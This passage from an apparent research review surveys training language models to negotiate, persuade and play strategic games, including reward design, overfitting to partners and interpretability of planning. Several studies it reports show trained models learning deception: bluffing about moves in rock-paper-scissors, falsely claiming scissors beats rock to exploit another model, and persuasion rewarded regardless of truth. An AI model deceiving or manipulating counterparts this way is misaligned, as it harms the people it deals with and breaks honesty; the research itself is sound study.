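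In Job Interview, the trained models held on to the terms that mattered most to them and gave way on others, rather than simply bargaining harder. The share of agreements that gave the worker its preferred workplace rose from 39 percent to about 70 percent. In Calendar, the trained model scheduled a meeting less often than a version trained only on Marketplace (74 against 92 percent), but it got its best available time more than twice as often (38 against 16 percent).

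### Predicting the counterpart and influencing it

Hua and colleagues tested more directly whether explicit reasoning about the counterpart helps. They prompted the untrained model to infer what the counterpart wanted, choose a move, and predict the response. Its average score across four tasks fell from 0.454 to 0.353.

Training on the same kind of reasoning had the opposite effect. The researchers had GPT-5.2 produce example negotiations. A model trained only on the moves in such examples averaged 0.500, and one also trained on the inferences and predictions averaged 0.546. More than half of that difference came from the Craigslist task, and the gains in the other three tasks were small. The training used no reinforcement learning, so the improvement came from imitating GPT-5.2's reasoning and not from practice.

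The untrained model inferred preferences fairly well, with 62 percent accuracy, but predicted the counterpart's next action with only about 54 percent accuracy. Training raised the accuracy of these predictions by about 30 percentage points. Among the trained models, those that predicted actions better also tended to bargain better, whereas skill at inferring preferences had little relation to bargaining performance. This is only a correlation, but it fits the finding of Cosentino and colleagues that models can have information about a counterpart's priorities and still fail to use it.

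He, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Strat-Reasoner*, made the accuracy of such predictions part of the reward. Before each move, their model writes a guess at what the opponent intended and what the opponent expects it to do, followed by its own intention and a prediction of the opponent's reply. During training, a language model compares the statements about the opponent with the opponent's actual reasoning and next move. The reward combines the average match with the result of the game. The method improved performance by an average of 22.1 percent across several games.

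Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *GameTalk*, got a very different result in rock-paper-scissors with conversation before the move. They barred the trained player from playing paper so that it had to use the conversation rather than choose at random. The untrained player won 17 percent of games, and one trained only on game outcomes won 42 percent. Adding a reward for accurate predictions of the opponent cut the win rate to 21 percent.

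A reward for influence worked much better. It measured the best result the player could expect, given how likely the opponent actually was to play each move. No move wins more than a third of the time against an opponent who is equally likely to play rock, paper or scissors, but rock always wins against one who has been persuaded to play scissors. With this reward, the player won 56 percent of games, even though its predictions of the opponent became slightly less accurate. Its usual tactic was to hint at one move and play another. In a pricing game, some trained models argued for high prices on both sides and then undercut their rival.

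The two studies may disagree because they used predictions differently. In *Strat-Reasoner*, the model predicts the opponent as part of the reasoning that leads to its move. In *GameTalk*, the researchers asked for the prediction separately, without letting the model reason first, so the model could have improved its predictions without using them. Asking this way may understate what the influential player knew about its opponent when it did reason. Even so, *GameTalk* shows that a model can learn to manipulate a particular opponent even when researchers can't detect an accurate opponent model.

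### Rewards for changing someone's mind

Persuasion doesn't end in a price that can be scored, and a final yes or no doesn't show which message made the difference. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures progress after every turn. In its method, PROBE-RPO, a 4-billion-parameter model tries to persuade a larger model, which plays a reluctant person with a hidden reason for resisting, such as a threat to their identity or a dislike of being pressured.

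After each reply, the researchers ask the simulated person three yes-or-no questions in a copy of the conversation that the persuader never sees. One is whether the person feels more open to the proposal than before. The belief score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no", averaged over the three questions, and the reward for the turn is half the change in that score. If a message moves the score from −0.6 to 0.2, it earns 0.4. The outcome counts for more, with 3 points for full acceptance and −3 for a rejection, plus an adjustment from a judge that rates the persuader's strategy.

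The trained persuader won full acceptance in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios. The same training without the turn-by-turn reward reached 35.8 percent, and the best untrained model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 25.8 percent. The turn-by-turn reward helps partly because of a weakness of GRPO described in the first section. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all end the same way, but changes in belief can still distinguish them.

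The belief reward worked only as a supplement. On its own, it produced 19.2 percent full acceptance, because the persuader made people more receptive without getting them to commit. Doubling its weight from the best setting cut acceptance to 30.0 percent. Each weight had only one training run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

Training also led the persuader to follow a sequence. It asked an open question about the person's concerns in about 80 percent of its first messages. It then moved on to practical details and requests for a decision. This sequence looks more like a plan than a low opening offer does, although Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a similar one without the training.

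*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its reward on the economic theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what to reveal to a receiver who knows the sender's motives and updates their beliefs rationally. Revealing part of the truth can work better than revealing all of it or none. The reward is the value to the sender of the receiver's final stance, minus the value of the stance the receiver would have taken without a message.

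Training increased how far a 3-billion-parameter model shifted the receiver's stance over three rounds of conversation, from an average of 0.21 points to 0.38 on a seven-point scale. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, achieved a shift of 1.27 points without this training. The choice of receiver mattered more than the training. The untrained small model shifted a receiver based on Mistral 7B by 1.34 points, over six times as far as it shifted the receiver used in training. Cheng and You present their framework as truthful persuasion, but their reward depends only on the receiver's stance, not on whether the messages are true.

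### Learned planning or recovered firmness

The bargaining results can be explained without planning. Developers train assistants to be open, agreeable and helpful, and these habits hurt them in a negotiation. The untrained buyers revealed their limits, made opening offers close to them and gave in after one refusal. Liu, Chen and colleagues, Hua and colleagues, and Bergemann and colleagues all attribute such behavior to earlier training. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly undid these habits and taught the models a few simple rules: open low, hide the limit and concede slowly.

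Several findings support this explanation. The trained models deliberated less, training on price haggling helped mainly with other price haggling, and the biggest gains came in the two price games, where these rules matter most. But none of these studies compared an assistant with the same model before its assistant training, so they don't test whether that training suppressed a skill the model already had. The 4-billion-parameter buyer, for example, may have almost never opened low because it had never learned to.

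Some of these behaviors take more than firmness. Holding on to the most valuable terms of a job offer requires choosing what to give up, and asking about someone's concerns before making a case requires putting steps in order. Liu, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that faced several buyers. It learned to probe them and to close deals with those who would pay more, so it acted partly to gain information. Each of these behaviors could still be a learned habit that works against simulated counterparts, and none of the studies tested whether the models compare possible futures before they act.

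As a control, researchers could instruct an untrained GPT-5.4 buyer to open at a fifth of the list price, never reveal its budget and concede in small steps. If that closed most of the gap between 0.402 and 0.766, the training had mainly supplied firmness. Neither Liu, Chen and colleagues nor Hua and colleagues report such a test. The result would also matter for safety, because anyone can make a model firmer with a few lines of instructions, whereas a skill that only appears after tens of thousands of practice negotiations requires access to training and a reward that a computer can score.

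## Whether trained social skill carries over to new counterparts

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works on the training partner, whether or not it would work on anyone else. The cologne seller in the first section refused $10 and immediately named $30 as its lowest price. If most training sellers respond this way, a buyer can earn high rewards by opening at $10 and waiting for the seller to reveal its limit. That habit would be much less useful against a seller that keeps its limit secret. Learning a habit that depends on one partner's quirks is called overfitting to that partner.

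A test is more likely to reveal overfitting the further it departs from training. Testing a trained buyer on new products with the same seller can show only that it hasn't memorized prices. A seller based on another model behaves differently, but models from one developer often share data and training methods, so a seller from another model family is a harder test. Testing in a new domain shows whether the skill depends on the subject matter, and only tests with people show whether it works on them. Liu, Chen and colleagues' buyer kept its lead against an unfamiliar GPT-5.4 seller, while Hua and colleagues found that skills carried over mostly between similar games.

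### Four sizes of seller, two unfamiliar buyers

*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) combined three of these tests: unseen models, an unseen model family and an unseen domain. They trained four sizes of the open model Gemma 4 to negotiate contracts of seven to ten terms as the seller. On some terms, such as price, one side's gain is the other's loss. Other terms may matter more to one side than the other, so trading concessions can benefit both. Each side knows only its own priorities. The seller scores from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, and −0.3 for no deal.

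The sellers practiced against GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini. The test buyers were GPT-5.6-Terra, a later model from the same family, and Claude Sonnet 5, from another developer. Every version of the seller faced the same 1,152 negotiations, which covered nine domains with 64 sets of private priorities in each, all played against both buyers. The sellers had never practiced used-car sales, one of the nine domains.

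The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's weights. The researchers first used one rate for all model sizes, then tried triple that rate with about half as many steps.

| Size | Score before training | Gain, shared rate | Gain, triple rate | Gain on car sales, shared rate | Gain on car sales, triple rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.422 | +0.001 | +0.037 | +0.006 | +0.059 |
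| 4.5B | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 | −0.003 | +0.042 |
| 12B | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 | +0.032 | +0.020 |
| 31B | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 | +0.008 | +0.006 |

At the shared rate, larger models gained more, and the smallest appeared unable to learn. At the triple rate, much of that pattern disappeared, and the 4.5B model gained the most. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each size only once at each rate, so they can't tell how much the gains would vary between runs. The two larger models also have a different architecture from the two smaller ones, and about half of the rise in gains at the shared rate falls between 4.5B and 12B, where the architecture changes. For these reasons, the researchers don't fit a scaling law.

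Most of the trained sellers did better against buyers they had never met, so at least some of what they learned carried over. The evidence that it carried over to a new domain, car sales, is weaker. Only two of the eight gains there were distinguishable from zero. But each version had only 128 car negotiations, which gives a margin of error of about 0.03, as large as the effects the researchers were looking for. They had planned to double that number in such a case but didn't because of the cost. The skill may have carried over to car sales a little or not at all.

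The 12B seller scored 0.525 before training and 0.601 after training at the triple rate. In the same role, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 and GPT-5.6-Terra 0.504. Because the 12B model already outscored both frontier models before training, its lead over them is a poor measure of how much it learned.

The larger sellers mainly learned to open with an ambitious proposal. The 12B seller named contract terms in its first message in 2.4 percent of negotiations before training and 76.6 percent after training at the triple rate. For the 31B seller, the share rose from 26.0 to 99.7 percent. These openings would have given the seller about 0.75 if the buyer had accepted them, and the final deals gave it about 0.13 less. A bold opening may work on many language-model buyers, so the skill could carry over without the seller understanding any particular buyer. However, the 4.5B seller had the largest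 gain and opened this way in only 20.7 percent of negotiations. A scripted seller that always opened this way would show how much the tactic is worth, but the researchers didn't test one.

### A gain against only one buyer

Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the 2.3B model at ten times the shared rate. Its average score rose by 0.050, more than at the triple rate, but the entire gain came against GPT-5.6-Terra, the buyer related to its training partners. The score rose by 0.112 against that buyer and fell by 0.012 against Claude Sonnet 5, a drop too small to distinguish from zero.

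This seller had also become repetitive. More than half of its messages began with "I appreciate", and 92 percent contained stray formatting code. When talks failed, it typically repeated the same refusal to concede in all twelve of its turns. The researchers' explanation is that such stubbornness works on GPT buyers but not on Claude Sonnet 5. A program had calculated every reward exactly, but which behavior earned a reward still depended on the training partners.

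Each family had only one test buyer, so the difference could come from those two models rather than from their families. Training that changes a model a lot also doesn't always cause overfitting. The 31B seller trained at the triple rate had moved further from its original behavior by the researchers' measure, but it scored almost the same against both buyers.

### When both sides learn

A frozen training partner never learns to resist exploitation. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, instead trained models against copies of themselves, so both sides kept learning. The models played social dilemmas, the family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

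In one of their games, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player privately draws rock, paper or scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. After exchanging messages, both players claim coins at the same time. If they claim more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their claims. Two players who always claim everything get five coins each, worth 50 to the winner and 5 to the other, so each averages 27.5 per round. If they report their hands honestly and give every coin to the winner, each averages 50.

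Ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each side maximizes its own reward, led to greedy play in every model family and game the researchers tried. In the coin game, the models told the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

Advantage Alignment, the method the researchers adapted for language models, takes account of the other player's interests and likely reactions. In simplified form, the training credit for a move is

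credit = own gain + c × counterpart's gain × own recent results

Gains and results are relative to what each player would normally expect, and c sets the strength of the added term. Suppose c is 0.5 and a generous claim lowers a player's reward by 1 and raises the counterpart's by 3. If the player's recent results are +2, the credit is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = +2, and training encourages generosity. If they are −2, the credit is −4, and training discourages it. The model learns to be generous when things have gone well with a counterpart and to retaliate when they haven't. It needs the counterpart's rewards only during training.

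The table shows the average reward per round for the player in each row of the coin game.

| Player | Against greedy | Against cooperative | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| Cooperative | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment player loses little to a greedy one, although it somewhat exploits players who always cooperate. A greedy player does worse against it than another Advantage Alignment player does, earning 30.0 rather than 41.6. When Piche and colleagues froze this model and trained a new one to beat it, the new one learned to cooperate.

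GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running at low reasoning effort, was easier to exploit. A model trained against a frozen copy of it learned to claim falsely that scissors beats rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the resulting split. The trick may not work on other models, but it doesn't have to if someone wants to exploit one widely used model and can train against it.

Advantage Alignment is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and all three runs with Olmo 3 broke down under the settings that had worked for Qwen 2.5.

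### Simulated customers and real ones

Studies of customer-service agents give the clearest figures on how far simulated people differ from real ones. In τ-bench, a standard test, an AI agent handles requests such as changing a flight or returning an order, and a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the easiest.

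The simulated customers volunteered more information than people did, stayed polite and rarely complained. About half of GPT-4o's messages contained polite wording, compared with 15 percent of people's, and 1 percent were short, compared with 29 percent of people's. On the researchers' 100-point scale of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. In a small trial, prompting GPT-5-mini to behave more like the real customers lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

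Simulators can also make an agent look worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent with people in the United States on 18 retail tasks. The agent's success rates with simulated customers on these tasks had ranged from 0 to 100 percent and averaged 50 percent. With people, it succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. The averages are close because larger errors in the simulated rates partly cancel out. On tasks where the agent had always failed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people, and on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent, it succeeded with only 39.0 percent. Some of this is probably chance, because the simulated rates came from five runs per task. The typical gap between simulated and human results was 15.1 percentage points, but it was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3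 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

These studies test finished agents. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of simulated user affects training in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, keeping everything else the same. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages to chatbots. Language-model judges scored the conversations from 0 to 100, and 283 people then compared the assistants on writing tasks.

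| Test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with role-playing simulator | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Score with fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Practice with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator, but people liked it no more than the untrained version. They slightly preferred the assistant that practiced with the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger simulator produced a significantly better assistant only when the simulator was fine-tuned. The judges may account for part of the gap between scores and people's preferences, since even the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator improved far more in the judges' scores than in people's preferences.

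Fine-tuning on human conversations isn't a general solution, however. The four specialized simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested resembled people less than most general-purpose models did, probably because they followed the detailed customer instructions poorly. Agents also don't always do worse with people than with simulators. *UserRL* (2025) describes two guessing games in which trained models scored higher with five real users than with the simulator, because the people gave hints.

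In all these studies, the user mostly wants the assistant to succeed. Figures for bargaining are scarcer and older. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) reports on models trained on Deal or No Deal through self-play. Their scores rose 14- to 17-fold in self-play but only 2.5- to 6-fold with people. The ratios are large partly because the untrained models scored so low, but they suggest that much of the improvement depended on playing against a copy, while a useful part carried over.

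### Self-play and varied partners

Self-play provides a partner that improves along with the model, so the model can't keep winning with a trick that its partner has learned to counter. But both sides share blind spots, and they can settle into habits that work only with copies of themselves. Keeping older versions as extra partners partly helps. In a version of the coin game with several kinds of items and no messages, Piche and colleagues' agents averaged 111 points with older versions in the pool and 83 without them, which is about what greedy play earns. But when agents trained with older versions and without Advantage Alignment, every run still ended in greedy play.

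Weis and colleagues did get agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, using ordinary reinforcement learning and varied training partners. When they trained two of the extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other toward cooperation. The result may differ from the coin game's because the partners included random strategies instead of only past copies, though the games and networks also differed greatly.

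Adding difficult partners to training is not enough either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imitated unclear customers by hiding up to 40 percent of their sentences from a tool-using agent. Training with these customers, alone or mixed with clear ones, didn't help the agent serve unclear customers by more than the usual variation between runs. In a smaller trial with two simulators of different sizes, each agent at first did better with the simulator it had trained on, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but further training reversed the order. A single test partway through training can therefore be misleading about how much a skill depends on the training partner.

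None of these pools includes people. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) propose training on records of real conversations instead in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. A company would deploy an assistant, record its conversations and their outcomes, and train a second model to predict the outcome from each message. Those predictions would then serve as rewards for training the assistant's individual replies, and the cycle would repeat without a simulator. So far the researchers have tested this only in negotiations between language models. The predictions are also unreliable for kinds of messages the assistant has rarely tried.

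### Learning about a counterpart during the conversation

Training can teach a buyer how different kinds of sellers tend to respond, but even a perfectly trained buyer has to work out during the conversation which kind it is facing. Suppose the buyer thinks a seller's cost is equally likely to be $23 or $45. A seller with the lower cost rejects an offer of $25 half the time, and one with the higher cost always rejects it, so a rejection raises the probability of the higher cost to two-thirds. If the seller then offers to accept $35, the lower cost becomes far more likely.

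*EpiAgent* (2026) tests whether making this inference explicit still helps after training. A single language model writes a guess about the counterpart's private information, then chooses a move based on it. The model is rewarded when the guess predicts what the counterpart does next, so it can learn without seeing the private information itself. In bargaining and in Kuhn poker, a simple game with three cards, this model beat one trained by reinforcement learning without the guessing step. Training the guesses separately improved results further, and altering them showed that they contributed to the model's choices. In *GameTalk*, that link between guess and move was missing, and rewarding predictions made play worse.

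Bao and colleagues found a related benefit in customer service. Their agent kept a written record of what it needed from the customer and what was still missing, and training used the record to compare similar moments in different conversations. When customers were unclear, the 2-billion-parameter model's success rate on booking tasks rose from 72.0 to 76.8 percent. That gain is smaller than the 6.1-point spread between identical training runs, but the method beat ordinary training in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and customer clarity. Simply telling an agent that replies might be incomplete made it ask questions five times as often but didn't improve its success rate.

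So building an opponent model during the conversation probably still helps after training, particularly with unfamiliar counterparts. In *EpiAgent*, a single model both guesses about the opponent and chooses the move, and Weis and colleagues' agents identified their opponents without a separate component, so this benefit doesn't establish a need for an external planner.

Developers can adapt an external opponent model to a new kind of counterpart without retraining the negotiator. But when the opponent model is a language model, as in the search of Liu, Wang and colleagues, it may predict people's behavior inaccurately. The customer-service studies suggest that language models overestimate how patient and agreeable people are. If the same bias affects bargaining, a search would overrate aggressive offers to people, and more simulations wouldn't correct the error.

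## Tests of whether models understand and use what the other side wants

Knowing what the other side wants helps a negotiator only if the negotiator acts on it. Cosentino and colleagues tested this by telling some models what the other side wanted and checking whether those models got better deals.

### An informed seller

The car sale had ten terms, including the price, the delivery date, the trade-in allowance, the interior and the service plan. For each negotiation, a program randomly set how much each side cared about each term. An informed model received a list of the other side's wishes, ranked as critical, important or flexible. It was also advised to use the critical ones as leverage and to concede nothing without getting something in return.

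Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated 100 times in each condition. A score of 0 means a side did no better than walking away, and 1 means it got its ideal contract.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

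When only the seller had the information, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is about three times its standard error. The seller's loss could be due to chance, but the data nearly rule out a benefit. These scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed talks count as zero, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's gain disappears. With DeepSeek-R1 in both roles, the buyer's score again rose, by 0.070, and the seller's fell by 0.016.

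The models had taken in the information. Another language model read their private reasoning and listed what they thought the other side wanted. Halfway through the talks, more than 70 percent of the wishes that informed buyers attributed to the seller were among the seller's five strongest. One informed buyer identified the seller's top three before anyone had made an offer. Because the ranking was in the informed buyers' prompts, this mostly shows that they had read it and kept it in mind. But uninformed models also did better than chance, so they could infer some priorities from the conversation alone.

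### Concessions without a return

To find out what went wrong, Cosentino and colleagues scored each new offer in two ways:

concession = sum of max(0, d × Δ) over the terms the model thinks the other side cares about

own gain = average of s × Δ over the model's own top priorities

Here Δ is the change in the model's offer on a term, with each term's range rescaled from 0 to 1. The variable d is the model's estimate of the direction the other side prefers, and s is the model's own preferred direction. Both are +1 or −1.

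Suppose a seller's top three priorities are a high price, a sedan and an annual service plan. It cuts its price by a fifth of the range, a concession of 0.2, because it thinks the buyer wants a lower price. If nothing else changes, its own gain is (−0.2 + 0 + 0) / 3, or about −0.07. If the new offer also adds the service plan, the gain is (−0.2 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.27. A good negotiator's concessions should usually be like the second offer, which leaves the seller better off overall.

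When the models conceded something, their own gain was typically near zero or negative, and when only one side had information, that side got the least in return. Qwen3 sellers tended to move toward what they thought the buyer wanted, while Qwen3 buyers moved away from what they thought the seller wanted. DeepSeek-R1 buyers were accommodating, like the Qwen3 sellers, so the buyers' firmness depended on the model.

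These measures miss anything a side gets in return a turn later, but the final contracts support the same conclusion. When the two sides wanted different car models, interiors, warranties or service plans, buyers got their choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price for it; the average difference was less than $1,000. The prompts may have contributed by telling both sides that reaching a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having.

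In 123 sedan sales, the final price closely followed the first price anyone named and had little to do with how much either side cared about price. The researchers didn't set the opening prices, so this is only a correlation. But it fits the training experiments, in which models improved largely by learning to make bolder opening offers.

### Two sensible plans that cancel out

The give-and-take template described in the first section was meant to fix these one-sided concessions. In one negotiation that used it, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Each plan made sense on its own, but the seller's undid the higher allowance that the buyer's was meant to secure.

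Giving both sides information made deals more efficient. The average distance from the nearest deal that neither side could improve without hurting the other fell from 0.084 to 0.053. With the template added, it was 0.058, and the result with DeepSeek-R1 was similar. Both sides always used the template, so the experiment can't show whether using it alone would give one side an advantage.

A template that prompts for one trade at a time can't replace search or training, because it doesn't simulate the other side's responses or reward concessions that bring gains later. Cosentino and colleagues tested neither search nor training, so their results give a reason to try both but don't show that either would work.

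### Opponents that predict the model's moves

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) studied a game in which using information about a counterpart takes a single step, whereas it is hard in a deal with ten terms. A seeker and a hider each choose one of two options at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse. Over a match of 50 rounds, a player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent.

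The models played against six programs. One chose at random with a fixed bias, one learned which choice had worked, and one repeated its choice after a win and switched after a loss. The other three were increasingly sophisticated, starting with ToM0, which estimated how often the model picked each option. ToM1 assumed the model was making the same kind of estimates about ToM1, and used them to predict the model's choice. ToM2 also considered that the model might reason like ToM1.

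Neither larger models nor more reasoning improved results steadily. Against ToM2, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Both would have done better by tossing a coin. More reasoning helped GPT-OSS-20B against ToM1 but not consistently against the others, as its scores as hider show:

| Opponent | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
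|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a win, switches after a loss | +28.6 | +33.9 | +30.4 |
| ToM1 | −6.0 | −4.3 | −0.6 |
| ToM2 | −1.6 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

Many of these comparisons combine older and newer runs with different settings, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the first row and the other two is much larger. The model easily exploited an opponent with a fixed habit but couldn't beat one that was predicting the model's behavior.

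The effects of training depended on the role and the opponent. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate good moves against the six programs. Against ToM2, its seeker score improved from −13.5 to +2.3, and its hider score, which had been −14.4, improved to −1.2. Against GPT-5.4, which it hadn't met in training, it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored more than 33 in both roles against the program with the win-and-switch habit. It scored about 1 or less against ToM2, and −8.6 and −17.5 against GPT-5.4.

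Better play didn't require accurate predictions of the opponent. The researchers knew the exact probability of each program's next move, so they could score the predictions. In a small test, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on both moves and written predictions had a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of 36 percentage points, compared with 23 for always answering "50 percent". A player can improve against ToM2 simply by becoming less predictable.

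### Inferring a belief and using it

Xie and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring what an opponent believed or acting on that belief. When they gave it the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probability of the opponent's next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases. When it had only the history of play, its estimates of what the opponent expected it to do were off by about 16 points, while always answering "50 percent" would have been off by 11.

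Giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's true belief in place of its own estimate raised the number of best choices from 36 to 52 out of 54. This in effect tests a reasoning model with a perfect belief calculator attached. A real calculator would have to infer the belief from the history of play. In another test, a predictor that worked from the history of play, and was trained on similar matches, had a typical error of 14 points, compared with 24 for GPT-5.4. The predictor had the advantage of that training, so the result supports specialized training as much as it supports an external component.

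These results probably differ from those for the car sale, where models had the information but didn't benefit from it, because choosing a move is easier here. Once a seeker knows where the hider will probably be, the best choice is obvious, but a car seller who knows what the buyer wants still has to decide what to ask for in return, and when. A planner that only estimates beliefs may therefore be enough in simple games, while complex negotiations also need help with choosing moves.

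Prompting a model to write out its prediction before it acts doesn't reliably help. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points as a hider against ToM2 when it had to write an estimate of the opponent before choosing, but showed no clear gain as a seeker. Qwen2.5-32B lost 27 to 32 points against the program with the win-and-switch habit. Hua and colleagues found that requiring such reasoning made a small model negotiate worse, but training it on examples of the reasoning helped.

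### Spotting patterns in rock-paper-scissors

Frontier models look stronger in repeated rock-paper-scissors. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), four reasoning models played 300-round games against 15 programs that 411 people had also played. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against programs with fixed habits, mainly because the models detected the habits sooner. By the end of the games, people were winning about as often as the models. GPT-4 had done worse than people in a similar ten-round test from 2024, so this ability improved quickly.

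The researchers then looked for simple programs to predict each player's moves. They used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly writes and revises code to raise a score. The program that predicted people's moves kept three counts, one for how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models kept nine counts, which also accounted for the opponent's previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept 27.

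The extra counts help against an opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors. It plays each move a third of the time, so a player with only three counts can't predict its next move. The nine counts show that paper always follows rock, which makes the next move easy to predict and beat.

These programs predict the players' moves well, but the networks may produce those moves in some other way. None of the programs allows for an opponent that is modeling the player in return, and the models did worse against computer opponents that adapted to them. This agrees with the hide-and-seek results. Larger models of the opponent helped to exploit its habits, but there is little sign that the models could outwit an opponent that was modeling them.

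### Plans inside networks

All these tests infer planning from behavior. Interpretability researchers instead look for it in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from those numbers. They can also steer the network, which means changing the numbers, and see whether its behavior changes.

The clearest evidence of a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no search program or built-in simulator. For each square, their probes predicted whether the network would later push a box off it, and in which direction. These predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes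 and backward from the targets. The network sometimes dropped a route that wouldn't work and found another, and its plans became more accurate when it had extra time before moving.

Steering showed that the plans affected behavior. The researchers altered the network's activations to favor a longer route than it would normally choose. The network then solved the puzzle by that route in 90 to 99 percent of attempts when the route was its own, and in 56 to 81 percent when it was a box's. Random changes of similar size worked far less often.

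So reinforcement learning can put something like a search procedure into a network's weights, which shows that the strongest kind of internalized planning is possible. However, Sokoban has no hidden information and no other player who responds to moves. The network's design also suited the game because it ran several rounds of computation per move and its layout matched the board.

The best-known example of planning in language models is rhyme. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line of verse ending in "grab it", chose "rabbit" as the rhyme before writing the next line. Changing this internal choice changed both the rhyme and the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) builds on this finding and counts a model as planning only if both effects occur.

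By this standard, the Qwen3 models they studied, with up to 14 billion parameters, planned very little. The largest could reliably choose "an" because it was about to write "accountant". In rhyming verse, steering the larger models often changed the final word, but the words before it didn't lead up to the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may push models to plan more, because a model that learns from its own outputs has to deal with the results of preparing a sentence badly. A natural test would be to study models trained on whole conversations.

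A successful probe isn't enough to show planning. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used probes to read the coming rhyme from the activations of Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at the end of the first line. The rhyme depended on that information only in Gemma-3-27B.

### Beliefs about other players

Nobody appears to have found a comparable plan for a whole conversation, though researchers have found representations of what other people believe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which probes on two small models could separately read what a character in a story believed and what was true. Steering these representations changed the models' answers to questions about beliefs. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that steering raised a model's accuracy on false-belief questions from 32.5 to 46.7 percent. Neither result shows planning, because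 nobody in a story reacts to the model's answer.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b during games. The games were repeated two-choice games, a simplified form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word. In four of five tests, probes of the models' internal activations could identify hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models could state them.

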